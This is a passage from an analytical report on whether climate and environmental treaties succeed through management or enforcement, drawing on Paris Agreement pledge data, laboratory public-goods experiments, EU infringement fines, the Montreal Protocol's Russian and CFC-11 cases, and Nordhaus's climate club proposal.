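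Comparing pledges with reports is another way to separate the two causes. A transparency report takes more technical work than a pledge, because a government has to measure its emissions sector by sector. A pledge needs some modelling, but mainly a political decision about how much to cut. If incapacity were the main obstacle, reports should have been late more often than pledges. But the committee's figures imply that 72 (60 percent) of the 120 parties that then had a firm reporting deadline met it, compared with 9 percent for pledges. The comparison somewhat favours reports, since the 120 exclude the poorest countries. Even so, a gap this large suggests that the difficulty for many governments was deciding what to promise.

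Ambiguity played a small part. The agreement requires "successive" pledges, and committee members disagreed about whether each must cover a later period than the last. They also disagreed about which countries count as developed and so must say in advance how much climate finance they will provide. Some members would let countries classify themselves, while others would use a list in the 1992 convention. Downs considers ambiguity accidental if the parties clear it up once they notice it. Members first recorded the two views on climate finance in April 2025 and were still recording them in July 2026. Since the answer determines who has to pay, the vagueness is probably deliberate.

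### Did the letters produce the pledges?

C2ES credits the committee with aiding the submission of 106 pledges. The committee itself counted 126 between April 2025 and July 2026, but a pledge submitted after a reminder might have been submitted anyway. The EU's pledge accounts for 28 of the 126 because it covers the Union and its 27 member states, and there is no sign that the committee's letter ended their dispute over a 2040 climate target.

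The timing of the pledges fits the diplomatic calendar better than it fits the letters. Only eight parties submitted pledges in the fifteen weeks after the April meeting. Another 33 did so by 2 October, a period that included a special UN climate event in New York on 24 September. Simon Stiell, the head of the UN climate secretariat, had also called September the real deadline because the UN would add up the pledges then. Another 75 arrived by late March 2026, a period that included the annual summit in Brazil. Shortly before the New York event, the UN secretariat said that around 190 countries intended to submit during 2025, according to an AFP report carried by TerraDaily. At least 50 of them did not, so intentions alone don't explain who submitted either.

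Earlier rounds had no such letters. In 2015, before the Paris Agreement existed, 147 parties to the 1992 convention had submitted plans by 1 October, about six months after an informal target date. Parties responded much faster than in 2025, and the main pressure on them was the approaching summit in Paris.

In the next round, Africa Sustainability Matters (2025) counts 48 submissions by the end of 2020, followed by a rush before the Glasgow summit in November 2021. The 48 covered 75 parties, because the EU's submission also covered its member states. By the start of the summit, 21 months after the original deadline, about 150 of the 193 parties (78 percent) had submitted. At the same point in the latest round, 167 of 194 (86 percent) had done so.

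The improvement of eight percentage points is a poor upper estimate of the letters' effect, because other factors also influenced governments. The pandemic delayed the Glasgow summit by a year, which gave governments a reason to wait. Many countries also had less to do in 2020, because their existing pledges already ran to 2030 and they only had to confirm or update them.

The committee's letters probably prompted replies. Between March and July 2026, after the committee had written individually to the silent parties and discussed naming them, the number of silent parties fell from 28 to 12. But only ten new pledges arrived in the same period. A ministry can answer a letter in an afternoon, and here, as with Kyoto's inventory systems, reminders seem to work best when the task takes little effort.

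Submitting a new pledge late also did little harm in itself. The committee regards a pledge as "maintained" if it covers the present date. All 194 parties met that test in July 2026 because their older pledges had not expired.

### How much the pledges ask for

Downs and colleagues would ask how far the pledges depart from what governments would do anyway. Climate Action Tracker, an independent group that rates governments' policies, provides one estimate in its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026). It expects 2.7°C of warming by 2100 if governments keep their current policies and 2.6°C if they all meet their targets for 2030 and 2035. Meeting the targets would therefore reduce global warming by about a tenth of a degree compared with current policies. Some countries' targets allow more emissions than their policies would produce, and for those countries the group uses the policies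 instead.

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) finds more depth. Its Emissions Gap Report compares projected emissions with the levels needed to meet the temperature goals. The 2025 edition projected warming of 2.8°C under current policies and 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries carried out their pledges in full. The lower range still counted the American pledge, and UNEP expected the US withdrawal to add back about 0.1°C. A change of method accounted for 0.1°C of the apparent improvement on the previous year's projections.

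By two estimates, the latest round of pledges achieved little. Climate Action Tracker projected 2.6°C of warming under the 2030 and 2035 targets both before and after the new pledges. A UN analysis of the first 86 pledges, summarised by IISD, a sustainable development institute, found that global emissions in 2035 would be about 12 percent below their 2019 level. UNEP's 2024 Emissions Gap Report had estimated that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require a 57 percent cut by then, as LSE (2025) notes.

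These comparisons may understate the effect of Paris, because existing policies could be a result of the agreement. *5 years of fighting climate change haven't done much* (Fraser, Borenstein and colleagues, 2026) reports that projected warming fell by about a degree in the first five years after the agreement and has stayed level in the five years since. The UN's draft decision for Antalya treated the whole fall since 2015 as evidence that the agreement is working. But solar panels and batteries also became much cheaper in those years, partly because of subsidies governments introduced before 2015. The UN analysis summarised by IISD projects that, without the pledges, emissions in 2035 would be 20 to 48 percent above 2019 levels. That range is more than twice as wide as the projected cut, so the effect of the agreement is very uncertain.

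The large emitters illustrate how hard it is to read a compliance rate when countries set their own targets:

- **India** pledged in 2022 to get half of its power capacity from sources other than fossil fuels by 2030. It got there in June 2025, five years early, so the pledge may have asked for little.
- **China** pledged to cut emissions to 7 to 10 percent below their peak by 2035, without saying when the peak would be or how high. Nobody can turn that into a number of tonnes until the peak has passed.
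- **The EU** pledged a 55 percent cut from 1990 levels by 2030, and in 2025 the European Commission estimated that national plans would deliver 54. But EU law makes the target binding, and member states can end up in court, so its progress says little about what Paris achieves by itself.
- **The United States** pledged under President Joe Biden to halve its emissions by 2030 from their 2005 level, and President Donald Trump has abandoned the effort.

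### Does review make governments promise more?

The designers of Paris expected each round of reporting and review to push the next round of pledges higher. That has not been tested yet, because the latest pledges were due in February 2025, six weeks after the first transparency reports. By July 2025, experts had reviewed the reports of only three parties, and other governments had questioned three. The stalled projections are therefore not evidence that review fails, and the improvement between 2015 and 2020 can't be credited to review because the reporting system had not yet begun. The first real test will be the next round of pledges, due on 11 February 2030.

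Outsiders already use transparency reports. For example, Elliott (2026) drew on them in *G20 Countries Have Submitted Climate Progress Reports for the First Time* to examine whether large economies were on track for their pledges. Whether such scrutiny changes policy depends on the country. For *Naming and shaming as a strategy for enforcing the Paris Agreement*, Dannenberg, Lumkowsky and colleagues (2023) surveyed diplomats and scientists who work on climate policy. Respondents expected public criticism to work best on countries with strong political institutions, ambitious pledges and a public that cares about climate change. If they are right, exposure has the least effect on the governments that most need it. But this is expert opinion, and nobody has yet measured how governments change their pledges after a review.

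Governments at COP31 could also have asked one another to revisit and strengthen their pledges before the next collective review of progress, as a draft of 16 November proposed. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the summit failed to agree on the pact that was to contain such requests. According to European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026), a small group of countries blocked any language on fossil fuels, and a larger group refused a text without it. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), written for an advocacy group, blames the EU for threatening to walk out.

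The talks also ended without agreement on guidance on what a pledge should contain, so the question passed to the next summit. Clearer rules are a remedy in managerial theory, but a few governments can block them at these summits. Downs warned that waiting for every country to agree would delay cooperation. The failure in Antalya has led to more calls to decide by vote.

### The United States leaves twice

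The United States has shown how easily a party can leave the Paris Agreement. Under Article 28, a party can give notice three years after the agreement enters into force for it, and the withdrawal takes effect a year later. The first Trump administration gave notice on 4 November 2019, the earliest possible day, and the country left a year later. It rejoined under Biden on 19 February 2021. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office, and it took effect on 27 January 2026. That month he also ordered the country to leave the 1992 convention.

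By the committee's measure, the United States complied almost until it left the agreement. The Biden administration submitted a pledge for 2035 in December 2024, making the United States one of about 18 parties to meet the deadline. The new administration had no intention of carrying out the pledge, but the committee could not have objected, because it may not consider whether a party achieves its pledge. Like Canada under Kyoto, the United States could lawfully avoid its commitments by leaving. In July 2026, the committee was still complaining that the UN registry listed the pledges of countries no longer in the agreement as "active".

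A managerial theorist can point out that no other country followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement. The number of parties fell from 195 to 194, and dozens of governments submitted pledges after the United States, the world's second-largest emitter, had announced its withdrawal. Chayes and Chayes predicted that parties would tolerate free riders in this way, though they thought that a flagrant breach by a major power could still make a regime collapse. The United States also sent no delegation to the 2025 summit in Brazil, its first absence since governments adopted the convention in 1992, according to C2ES, but the governments that attended still reached an agreement.

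The enforcement theory explains the same facts by how little membership requires of governments. A government that dislikes its pledge can write a weaker one or miss it without penalty, so it gains little by leaving. On this view, the stable membership shows mainly that Paris is shallow. The two theories would make different predictions if the agreement began to demand more. Stiell told reporters that Paris was working, but "where it's lacking is enforceability".

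### A court opinion as a possible penalty

Some governments have looked outside the treaty for a means of enforcement. The Pacific island state of Vanuatu led a campaign for the UN General Assembly to request an advisory opinion on climate change from the International Court of Justice, which the court gave on 23 July 2025. The judges unanimously found that states have binding duties, and read the Paris Agreement more strictly than many governments had.

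In the court's view, a party's pledge must reflect its highest possible ambition, and the pledges together must be capable of meeting the 1.5°C goal. Each party must also make a serious effort to achieve its pledge, which the court treated as a duty of due diligence. Missing the pledged target is not in itself a breach. But a government that made no real effort would be in breach, and so might one that submitted a pledge well below what it could manage. The Paris committee is not allowed to consider whether a party's pledge or effort was adequate.

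The court also held that every state has a duty under customary law to prevent significant harm to the climate, whether or not it belongs to the climate treaties. A country that leaves Paris therefore still has this duty. It may find it harder to show that it is meeting the duty, because the court treated good-faith compliance with the treaties as a sign that a state is doing so.

A state that breaks these duties may have to stop the breach, promise not to repeat it and pay compensation. In enforcement theory's terms, the opinion adds a possible penalty to an agreement that had none. The expected penalty is small for now, because advisory opinions do not bind states and a claimant seeking compensation must show a sufficiently direct and certain link between one country's breach and a particular harm. The judges said this was difficult but not impossible.

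The court can hear a case between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, and China has none in force, so the two largest emitters would normally have to agree before another state could sue them there. National courts are a more likely route, since they can cite the opinion when ruling on claims against their own governments and can order those governments to act.

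## Laboratory experiments on pledges, review and penalties

In laboratory experiments, researchers randomly assign volunteers to groups that play the same game under different rules, such as with and without penalties. They cannot make this comparison with the Paris Agreement itself. Random assignment removes the selection problem, because the players do not choose their rules. The obvious limitation is that the players are mostly students playing for small sums, not governments.

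### The public-goods game

Most of these experiments are versions of the public-goods game. Each player gets some money and decides how much of it to put into a shared fund. The experimenter then pays every player a return on the total, including players who put in nothing. If a contribution of 10 cents pays 5 cents to each of five players, the group receives 25 cents but the contributor ends up 5 cents poorer, so a selfish player gives nothing.

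Real players are less selfish than that, at least at first. In a single round they typically give around half of their money, but cooperation tends to decay over repeated rounds. Reuben and Riedl found in *Enforcement of Contribution Norms in Public Good Games with Heterogeneous Populations* that without punishment all groups drifted towards free riding, while groups whose members could punish one another settled into stable patterns of contribution.

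Climate versions add a threshold for the group's total contribution. If the group falls short, every player loses a large sum, which represents a climate catastrophe. Some versions last for ten rounds, so the group also has a deadline. Players usually begin by proposing a group target and pledging an individual amount, but neither is binding.

### Review raised promises more than contributions

Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, designed a game to resemble the Paris Agreement. The players were 195 students at the University of Magdeburg, in 39 groups of five. Each player had five chips worth €0.10 each and fifteen worth €1 each, and every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If a group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, each member lost €20. Each chip beyond 50 cut the risk of that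 loss by two percentage points.

An expensive chip was then worth €0.45 to each player, the €0.05 return plus 2 percent of €20. It was worth €2.25 to the group but cost its owner €1. Each player would earn €24 if everyone gave everything and €14.50 if everyone gave nothing.

In three of the four versions of the game, the players reviewed one another by giving grades from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), as German schools do. Depending on the version, they gave the grades after the pledges, between two rounds of contributions, or after both rounds. The grades did not affect anyone's earnings.

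Without review, players proposed an average target of about 79 chips. They proposed about 92 when they knew that grading would follow the pledges or come at the end. Pledges also rose, mostly because players pledged more when the target was higher. Contributions rose least. Groups without review gave about 58 chips, or 46 percent of the money they could have given, which left an 84 percent risk of catastrophe. With grading at the end, groups gave about 69 chips, or 60 percent of the money, and the risk was 62 percent. Even that difference fell just short of statistical significance, and the other two forms of review had no clear effect on contributions. But with only nine or ten groups in each version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

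The players did notice broken promises. Before anyone had contributed, they gave better grades to those who pledged more. At the end, if two players had contributed the same amount, the one who had pledged more got the worse grade. The game was then over, so nobody could respond to a bad grade, and the final review could influence players only if they anticipated it. Under the Paris Agreement, by contrast, criticism is meant to influence the next round of pledges.

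Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021), in *Can the Paris Agreement deliver ambitious climate cooperation?*, tested ways of raising contributions over time. Neither pledge-and-review nor starting with an easier problem improved cooperation, and the easy start did not build trust, which counts against the transformationalist advice to begin with undemanding commitments. But pledge-and-review did make groups more efficient in a laboratory version of the bargaining that Harstad modelled, perhaps because players could safely test whether their partners were willing to cooperate.

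### Known and unknown thresholds

Groups can cooperate without any penalty in the rules if they know exactly where the catastrophe begins. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) had 500 students play in groups of ten. Each player again had cheap and expensive chips, and everyone in a group lost €15 if the group's total contribution fell below a threshold. In one version, the threshold was 150 chips out of a possible 200. In the other four, the players knew only a range around 150, and a computer picked the threshold at random after they had contributed.

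Suppose the group is about to reach the top of the range, and one player considers keeping an expensive chip. Keeping it saves €0.95, the price of €1 less the return of €0.05. If the range is 145 to 155, the missing chip adds ten percentage points to the risk of losing €15, an expected loss of €1.50, so the player does better to contribute. If the range is 140 to 160, the missing chip adds only five points, an expected loss of €0.75, so the player does better to keep it. Keeping the chip is the better choice whenever the range is more than about 15.8 chips wide.

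| Threshold | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 for certain; the rest had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None for certain; one had a 7% chance | 18% |

Players in all five versions made public pledges and had the same abilities. Only the incentive changed, and the share who kept their word fell from 98 to 18 percent. This is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to keep promises. Players said afterwards that they had pledged to signal what they would give when the range was narrow or absent, but mainly to get others to give more when it was wide.

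A known threshold works like a penalty that nobody has to impose and that the players cannot agree to forgive. It turns the problem into a coordination game, which Downs thought needed little enforcement.

Later experiments gave players more time and found a similar pattern. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), groups of six played for ten rounds, and each player had $40. When the players knew that they needed $120, 90 percent of groups raised it. When they knew only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240, 30 percent of groups raised $120. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups were warned that the threshold was within 10 percent of $120, and 70 percent of these groups reached $120. But there were only ten groups in each version, so the improvement could have been due to chance.

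Knowing the threshold helps less when reaching it takes larger contributions. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, by Hurlstone, White and Newell, reports a larger online experiment with 750 adults, in which each member of a five-person group received 40 tokens. Every group reached a known threshold of 100 tokens, half of what its members had. When the known threshold was 150, 64 percent of groups reached it, even though reaching it together was still in each player's interest. When the threshold was uncertain, somewhere between 100 and 200, 28 percent of groups reached 150. Depth therefore made cooperation harder even when no player could gain by cheating while the others contributed their share.

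Climate scientists cannot locate real thresholds nearly this precisely. Barrett and Dannenberg cite evidence that the polar ice sheets once tipped when carbon dioxide was between 350 and 550 parts per million. If their model is even roughly right, fear of a tipping point will not by itself sustain a climate treaty.

### Penalties that players could avoid

Kyoto's penalty for excess emissions was too weak to show what a strong one would have done. *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* (Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim, 2025) tested an automatic penalty. The researchers recruited 371 people through the National University of Singapore to play online in groups of three. Each player chose an output between 0 and 40 units and earned money on every unit. But the higher the group's total, the more likely each player was to suffer a disaster and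 earn nothing that round. The group did best if each member produced 19.2 units, while the researchers' model predicted that selfish players would each produce 25.8.

After three rounds, some groups could make agreements. Members pledged not to exceed a certain output, voted on the set of pledges, and then decided individually whether to join. In some of these groups, a member who exceeded the pledge automatically lost 8 points for each excess unit, while each unit earned 12 points. Players in some groups also rated one another after every round, and the researchers had a tree planted in the name of whoever finished with the best reputation.

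| Rules | Players who joined | Pledges below the player's earlier output | Choices that kept the pledge | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | – | – | – | 23.5 |
| Ratings only | – | – | – | 23.2 |
| Pledges | 85% | 33% | 91% | 23.6 |
| Pledges and ratings | 89% | 16% | 94% | 23.5 |
| Pledges and penalties | 80% | 19% | 98% | 24.0 |
| Pledges, penalties and ratings | 67% | 13% | 96% | 23.6 |

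Penalties raised compliance from 91 to 98 percent but did not reduce output. They were large enough that, if everyone had joined and pledged the best level for the group, each player would have had a reason to keep that pledge. But most players pledged no less than they were already producing, and others stayed out. Barrett had predicted similar behaviour under Kyoto.

These results supply the comparison missing from the school-board argument. Groups with pledges and no penalties complied 91 percent of the time, yet produced as much as groups with no agreement. In the groups with pledges, players who joined produced less than players who stayed out, even after the researchers controlled for earlier output. Someone who had only field data and compared members with non-members might have concluded that the agreement caused that gap.

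Players who produced more lost reputation points in the ratings, but this public pressure did not lead them to produce less afterwards.

### Punishing those who stay out

Del Ponte's players could escape the penalty by not joining. Aakre, Helland and Hovi (2016), in *When Does Informal Enforcement Work?*, tested what happens when players can also punish those who stay out. The power to punish violators did not improve compliance by itself, but it did so significantly when players could also punish non-members. Players were also more willing to pay for punishment when they could use it against both groups. Earlier experiments had found that punishment increases cooperation, but they forced everyone to take part, and a treaty cannot force countries to join.

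A deposit can also make a penalty credible, because members hand over the money before they have any reason to cheat. Cherry and McEvoy (2013), in *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*, let players pay a deposit on joining and get it back if they contributed. When the agreement took effect only if everyone joined, groups achieved nearly all the gains possible from full cooperation. When it could take effect without some players, deposits helped far less and sometimes disrupted cooperation.

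The rule that everyone must join acts as a threat, because any player who refuses ends the agreement for all. The threat may be credible among a few students. Among almost two hundred governments, the rule would give each one a veto, and the others would be tempted to go ahead without a government that refused.

The size of a penalty matters, but even one too small to make cheating unprofitable can still help. Del Ponte and colleagues review experiments in which groups voted on whether to adopt automatic penalties. In the economists Tyran and Feld's version, a penalty large enough to deter free riding raised contributions significantly, while a smaller one had no clear effect. But Cherry and McEvoy (2017), in *Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements*, found that deposits too small to deter free riding could still help, even when players were unsure how much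 they would gain from cooperating. They think paying a deposit helps players coordinate. The enforcement theory does not predict this result if it assumes that penalties work only by making cheating unprofitable.

A penalty can also fail when it is large enough in theory to deter cheating. In the experiment reported in *The Problem of Maintaining Compliance within Stable Coalitions* (McEvoy, Murphy and colleagues, 2008), members of an agreement paid for an enforcer who inspected them at random and fined violators. The expected fine was large enough that complying paid at least as well as cheating, but a significant number of members cheated anyway. Groups also formed agreements less often, because more players had to join before the benefits covered the cost of enforcement. Requiring everyone to join raised total contributions but didn't change the compliance rate. The researchers concluded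 that enforcement has to be stricter than the theory suggests.

Trade could provide a penalty from outside the agreement. In the one laboratory test covered here, *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) found that linking trade to a shared problem could help or hurt, depending on how much players gained from trade compared with solving the problem.

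### What students can show about governments

The stakes were small. Players in the pledge-and-review game could earn at most €38.50, and those in Singapore earned an average of 10.70 Singapore dollars for half an hour. It probably matters more that the students playing these games did not have to face voters, a coal industry or a finance ministry.

Some of the game's simplifications make cooperation look easier than it is among countries. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that their players could see exactly what everyone gave, whereas countries state their pledges in different units, and a country's emissions are only a rough guide to its effort. Their groups had only five members, and free riding usually gets worse as groups grow. The game also left out leakage, in which emissions cuts in one country lead to higher emissions in others.

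Other omissions make cooperation look harder than it is. The players were anonymous, so a bad grade could not hurt their reputations after the game. Most could exchange only numbers, although Del Ponte and colleagues cite some evidence that people cooperate more when they can talk freely. Diplomats know one another and talk for years. The games also lacked law and ministries with routines, which Chayes and Chayes think help keep states compliant.

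Above all, the experiments cannot test the managerial account of why states fail to comply. In several of them, players had to answer questions about the rules correctly before they could start, so ambiguity played little part. Every player also had enough money to contribute. The results show that a good deal of free riding remains without ambiguity or a lack of means, but not how much real-world noncompliance those two causes explain or whether aid would fix it.

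The games are better evidence than the treaties on the enforcement theory's claims about incentives, because researchers changed one rule at a time. The tanker regime improved inspection and raised penalties together, and Kyoto combined suspension with advice. Groups in the Singapore experiment differed only in their rules, and the penalty clearly improved compliance without reducing emissions. This supports the theory's claim that states will avoid deep commitments when they can, but it undermines the hope that adding penalties to voluntary pledges would be enough.

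Survey experiments come closer to politics, since elected governments have to care what voters think. According to Del Ponte and colleagues, Tingley and Tomz found in 2020 that Americans prefer climate pledges that promise neither too much nor too little. If voters also dislike broken promises, as Tomz's earlier surveys suggest, a cautious government has a reason to pledge what it is sure to achieve, which is close to what the players in Singapore did. But voters who want their own government to make sensible promises may not want it to punish another country, especially if the punishment raises prices at home.

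Punishment is also easier in the laboratory than between states. In the Singapore game, the software charged violators automatically, whereas in most treaties another government would have to choose to punish them.

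## Regimes and proposals that join aid to trade penalties

In the European Union, an independent body decides when to act against a government that breaks the rules, and it usually tries help and negotiation first. The Montreal Protocol offered poor countries money and barred trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that had not joined. Both cases suggest that help and penalties can strengthen each other, though it is often hard to tell which had more effect. Economists have proposed similar trade penalties for climate. The EU's new carbon levy on imports resembles such a penalty but is not one.

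### From advice to fines in the European Union

Tallberg (2002), in *Paths to Compliance*, argues that the managerial and enforcement theories describe different stages of one escalating process. The EU first tries to prevent breaches by giving money to governments that struggle to adapt, extra time to new members, and guidance on unclear rules. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then monitors governments, largely through complaints from citizens and companies. If it suspects a breach, it talks to the government informally, sends a formal notice, sets out its legal case in a "reasoned opinion", and finally goes to the European Court of Justice. Since 1993 the court has been able to fine a government that ignores its judgment.

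Most cases end early. Between 1978 and 2000 the Commission sent 15,577 formal notices to twelve member states. Only 38 percent of these cases reached a reasoned opinion, and 11 percent reached the court. A managerial theorist would say that talking cleared up misunderstandings, while an enforcement theorist would say that governments feared the next step. Governments had reason to fear it, since the Commission won about 90 percent of the judgments.

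The introduction of fines is more informative. Before 1993 the court could already clarify the rules and the Commission could already put pressure on governments, yet governments ignored a growing number of judgments. Between 1997 and 2000 the Commission proposed fines of €6,000 to €264,000 a day in 21 cases, and the court had to impose one only once, over waste dumping in Crete. In the 1990s the Commission also began to publish scoreboards of violations and encourage more complaints, so comparing the periods before and after 1993 does not isolate the effect of fines. Still, France settled a case when faced with a fine, after eleven years in which explanation and persuasion had failed to make it comply with the judgment.

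Tallberg finds that both incapacity and self-interest cause breaches in the EU, but incapacity doesn't explain the most stubborn ones well. The Commission took 16 percent of its cases against Belgium to court, compared with 5 percent of those against Portugal, a poorer country.

Few treaties could copy this system. Governments rarely sue one another, because they fear retaliation and diplomatic trouble. The Commission has no such worry, and it was opening more than 800 cases a year when governments were bringing about thirty a year to the World Trade Organization. Individuals can also sue their own governments in national courts for breaking EU law. Tallberg doubts that most governments want to hand over so much power. EU members also have far more to lose by leaving than Canada did by leaving Kyoto, so a fine is less likely to drive them out.

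### Money and trade limits in the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol has no such court and is closer to the climate treaties in subject. It restricts chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals, which are powerful greenhouse gases once common in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. The atmospheric scientist Guus Velders and colleagues estimated in 2007 that by 2010 the decline in these chemicals would be doing five to six times as much for the climate as Kyoto's first round of targets.

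Developing countries received later deadlines and help from a Multilateral Fund, which governments set up in 1990 with $240 million from richer members. China and India had demanded financial help as a condition of joining. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

Members of the Montreal Protocol may not trade the controlled chemicals with nonmembers, or import certain products that contain them from nonmembers. *Compliance and Transition* (Werksman 1996) describes a wider ban that the protocol allows, on goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs. Members decided in 1993 that this was impractical but kept the option open. The trade limits make it costly to stay out. They also reduce leakage, because a CFC factory that moves to a nonmember can no longer sell to members.

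A committee of ten parties handles suspected breaches. The secretariat, another party or the country struggling to comply can bring a case. The committee looks for an amicable solution and reports to the annual meeting of all the parties, which can offer aid, issue a caution or suspend rights under the treaty, including the right to trade as a member.

### Russia's missed deadline

In May 1995 Russia told the other parties that it would miss the deadline of 1 January 1996 for phasing out CFCs. The committee treated the announcement as a self-reported breach. Russia had met its earlier targets only because its economy had collapsed. It asked for up to five more years, financial aid and no new trade restrictions. It argued that the end of the Soviet Union was an event beyond its control, which is very close to the managerial account of why states fail to comply.

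The parties combined aid to Russia with limits on its trade. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VII/18*, adopted in December 1995, Russia could export the chemicals to industrialised members of the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, if they did not resell them. The decision also recommended aid, but made payment depend on Russia settling any questions about its reports with the committee. Russia objected and demanded a vote, but the meeting declared a consensus. Werksman notes that the decision did not explicitly ban exports to developing countries, though Russia went on to restrict them. Some of the developing countries that pressed for tighter limits competed with Russia in selling CFCs. They would have gained from punishing Russia, so they did not face the problem in Barrett's model, where punishers lose by carrying out their threat.

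The Global Environment Facility (GEF), an international fund, released its aid in stages. A year later the parties formally found Russia in breach and kept the money conditional (UNEP Ozone Secretariat, *Decision VIII/25*). But the first projects paid factories to stop using CFCs while other Russian factories went on making them cheaply. According to the World Bank's *Implementation Completion Report* (2004), users were therefore slow to switch, and producers would not stop unless somebody paid them.

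Ten governments and the GEF then put up $26.2 million, most of it to compensate seven producers, as edie's *West to pay Russia to close down ozone depleting plants* reports. The producers received the money after inspectors confirmed the closures, and the World Bank was to monitor the sites for another five years, according to edie's *Russia ends production of ozone depleting substances*. Russia still missed its interim targets for 1999 and 2000. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIII/17* records that Russia stopped producing CFCs on 20 December 2000, so in practice it took the five years it had asked for.

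Payment probably mattered more than the trade limits. Werksman had expected this in 1996, because the limits were vague and the investments were specific. Like other conditional aid, the payments fit both theories. Russian production, weighted by the damage it does to ozone, rose from 14,196 tonnes in 1998 to 28,975 in 2000, the last year before closure. Producers may have hoped for larger payments, the side effect that Downs warned about, or they may have been selling what they still could.

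### The illegal CFC-11

No country reported the next large breach. In May 2018 the American atmospheric scientist Stephen Montzka and colleagues wrote in *Nature* that the concentration of CFC-11, a chemical used to make insulating foam, had been falling only about half as fast since 2012 as before. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, but the measurements implied that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter.

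Two months later the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that eighteen companies in China had admitted using CFC-11. It was cheaper than the legal alternative and, they said, made better foam. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces.

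The parties to the protocol expressed serious concern in November 2018 and asked for more information. The Chinese government inspected foam makers, shut down illegal production and prosecuted offenders. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their 2008–2012 average, and emissions from eastern China had also dropped sharply. The timing suggests that exposure and policing ended most of the illegal production, though the measurements cannot separate their effects.

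The case supports the managerial theory's emphasis on transparency, but the information came from air samples and undercover interviews because the problem did not appear in official reports. Although the Multilateral Fund had agreed in 1999 to pay China $150 million to close its CFC plants, aid alone could not stop other firms from starting up later. Chinese law deterred them, and the government had reasons besides embarrassment to enforce it, since it was still receiving money from the Fund to phase out other chemicals.

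### How deep was the ozone treaty?

If the protocol required little that countries would not have done anyway, its good record is weak evidence for or against either theory. Barrett's 1994 article gave a reason to suspect this, since large treaties in his models form mainly when cooperation adds little. An American estimate also supported the suspicion. In 1988 the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol's cuts would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $1.4 trillion even if no other country took part.

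The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler tested the idea in their 1997 paper, *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good*. They studied how much 61 countries cut their CFC emissions between 1986 and 1989, before the protocol required any cuts. Many countries cut by much more than the protocol would first require, and richer and politically freer countries cut more. Murdoch and Sandler concluded that the early cuts looked voluntary.

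But their data end in 1989, and the treaty became much stricter afterwards. Most of the governments that had cut early also did not need persuading. Duncan Brack's 1996 study of the treaty's trade rules describes South Korea as planning to expand its own CFC production, then joining after it saw what exclusion from member markets would cost. The two breaches are further evidence of depth, because they show that some producers had strong reasons not to comply. Russian producers would not close until they received compensation, and some Chinese firms still found CFC-11 worth the legal risk decades after the treaty was signed.

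Cheap substitutes explain much of the rest, because they lowered the gain from cheating for most users. This effect depends heavily on relative prices, as the CFC-11 case shows. The cheating took place in an industry where the banned chemical was again the cheaper choice.

### Nordhaus's climate club

Countries that stay out of a climate treaty still benefit from its members' emissions cuts, but the members could restrict trade with them. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed that a group of countries agree on a minimum carbon price. Each member could reach that price through a tax or a permit market and would keep the revenue. Members would charge a uniform tariff on all imports from countries outside the club, regardless of the goods' carbon content. He thought that a tariff on carbon content alone would be complicated and too weak to persuade a government to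 join.

A country then compares the cost of the carbon price with the cost of the tariff. Suppose that a price of $25 a tonne would cost a country $8 billion a year, and that each percentage point of tariff would cost it $3 billion. A tariff of 3 percent is enough to make it join. If the cost of each further tonne rises steadily, doubling the carbon price doubles the cuts and quadruples their total cost. At $50 the country would pay $32 billion, and only a tariff of about 11 percent would bring it in. At $100 the figure is about 43 percent. (This ignores what the country gains from its own cuts, which is usually small.)

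Nordhaus's simulations of fifteen regions also fit the enforcement theory's claim that deeper agreements need stronger penalties. With no tariff, no club survived. At carbon prices of $12.50 and $25, a tariff of a few percent brought in all or nearly all of the regions. A price of $50 required a tariff of around 5 percent or more, and at $100 even a 10 percent tariff did not sustain a large club.

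The proposal also addresses Barrett's worry about threats that nobody wants to carry out. A large group of importers can gain from a small tariff, because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep their customers. Members would therefore not be tempted to waive the tariff for outsiders.

That answer depends on outsiders not retaliating, which the simulations assume. If a large economy stayed out and put tariffs on the club's exports, members would also have to weigh the losses from those tariffs, and a small club might break up before it grew. In Barrett and Dannenberg's laboratory test, linking trade to a shared problem sometimes made things worse, which is a reason to take this risk seriously.

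Trade law is another obstacle. WTO members generally have to treat one another's goods alike, with exceptions for some measures, such as those that conserve natural resources. A uniform tariff is hard to defend as conservation because it falls equally on coal-fired steel and hand-woven carpets. Nordhaus proposed changing the law to allow climate tariffs and forbid retaliation against them, but this would need the consent of many countries that the tariff would hit.

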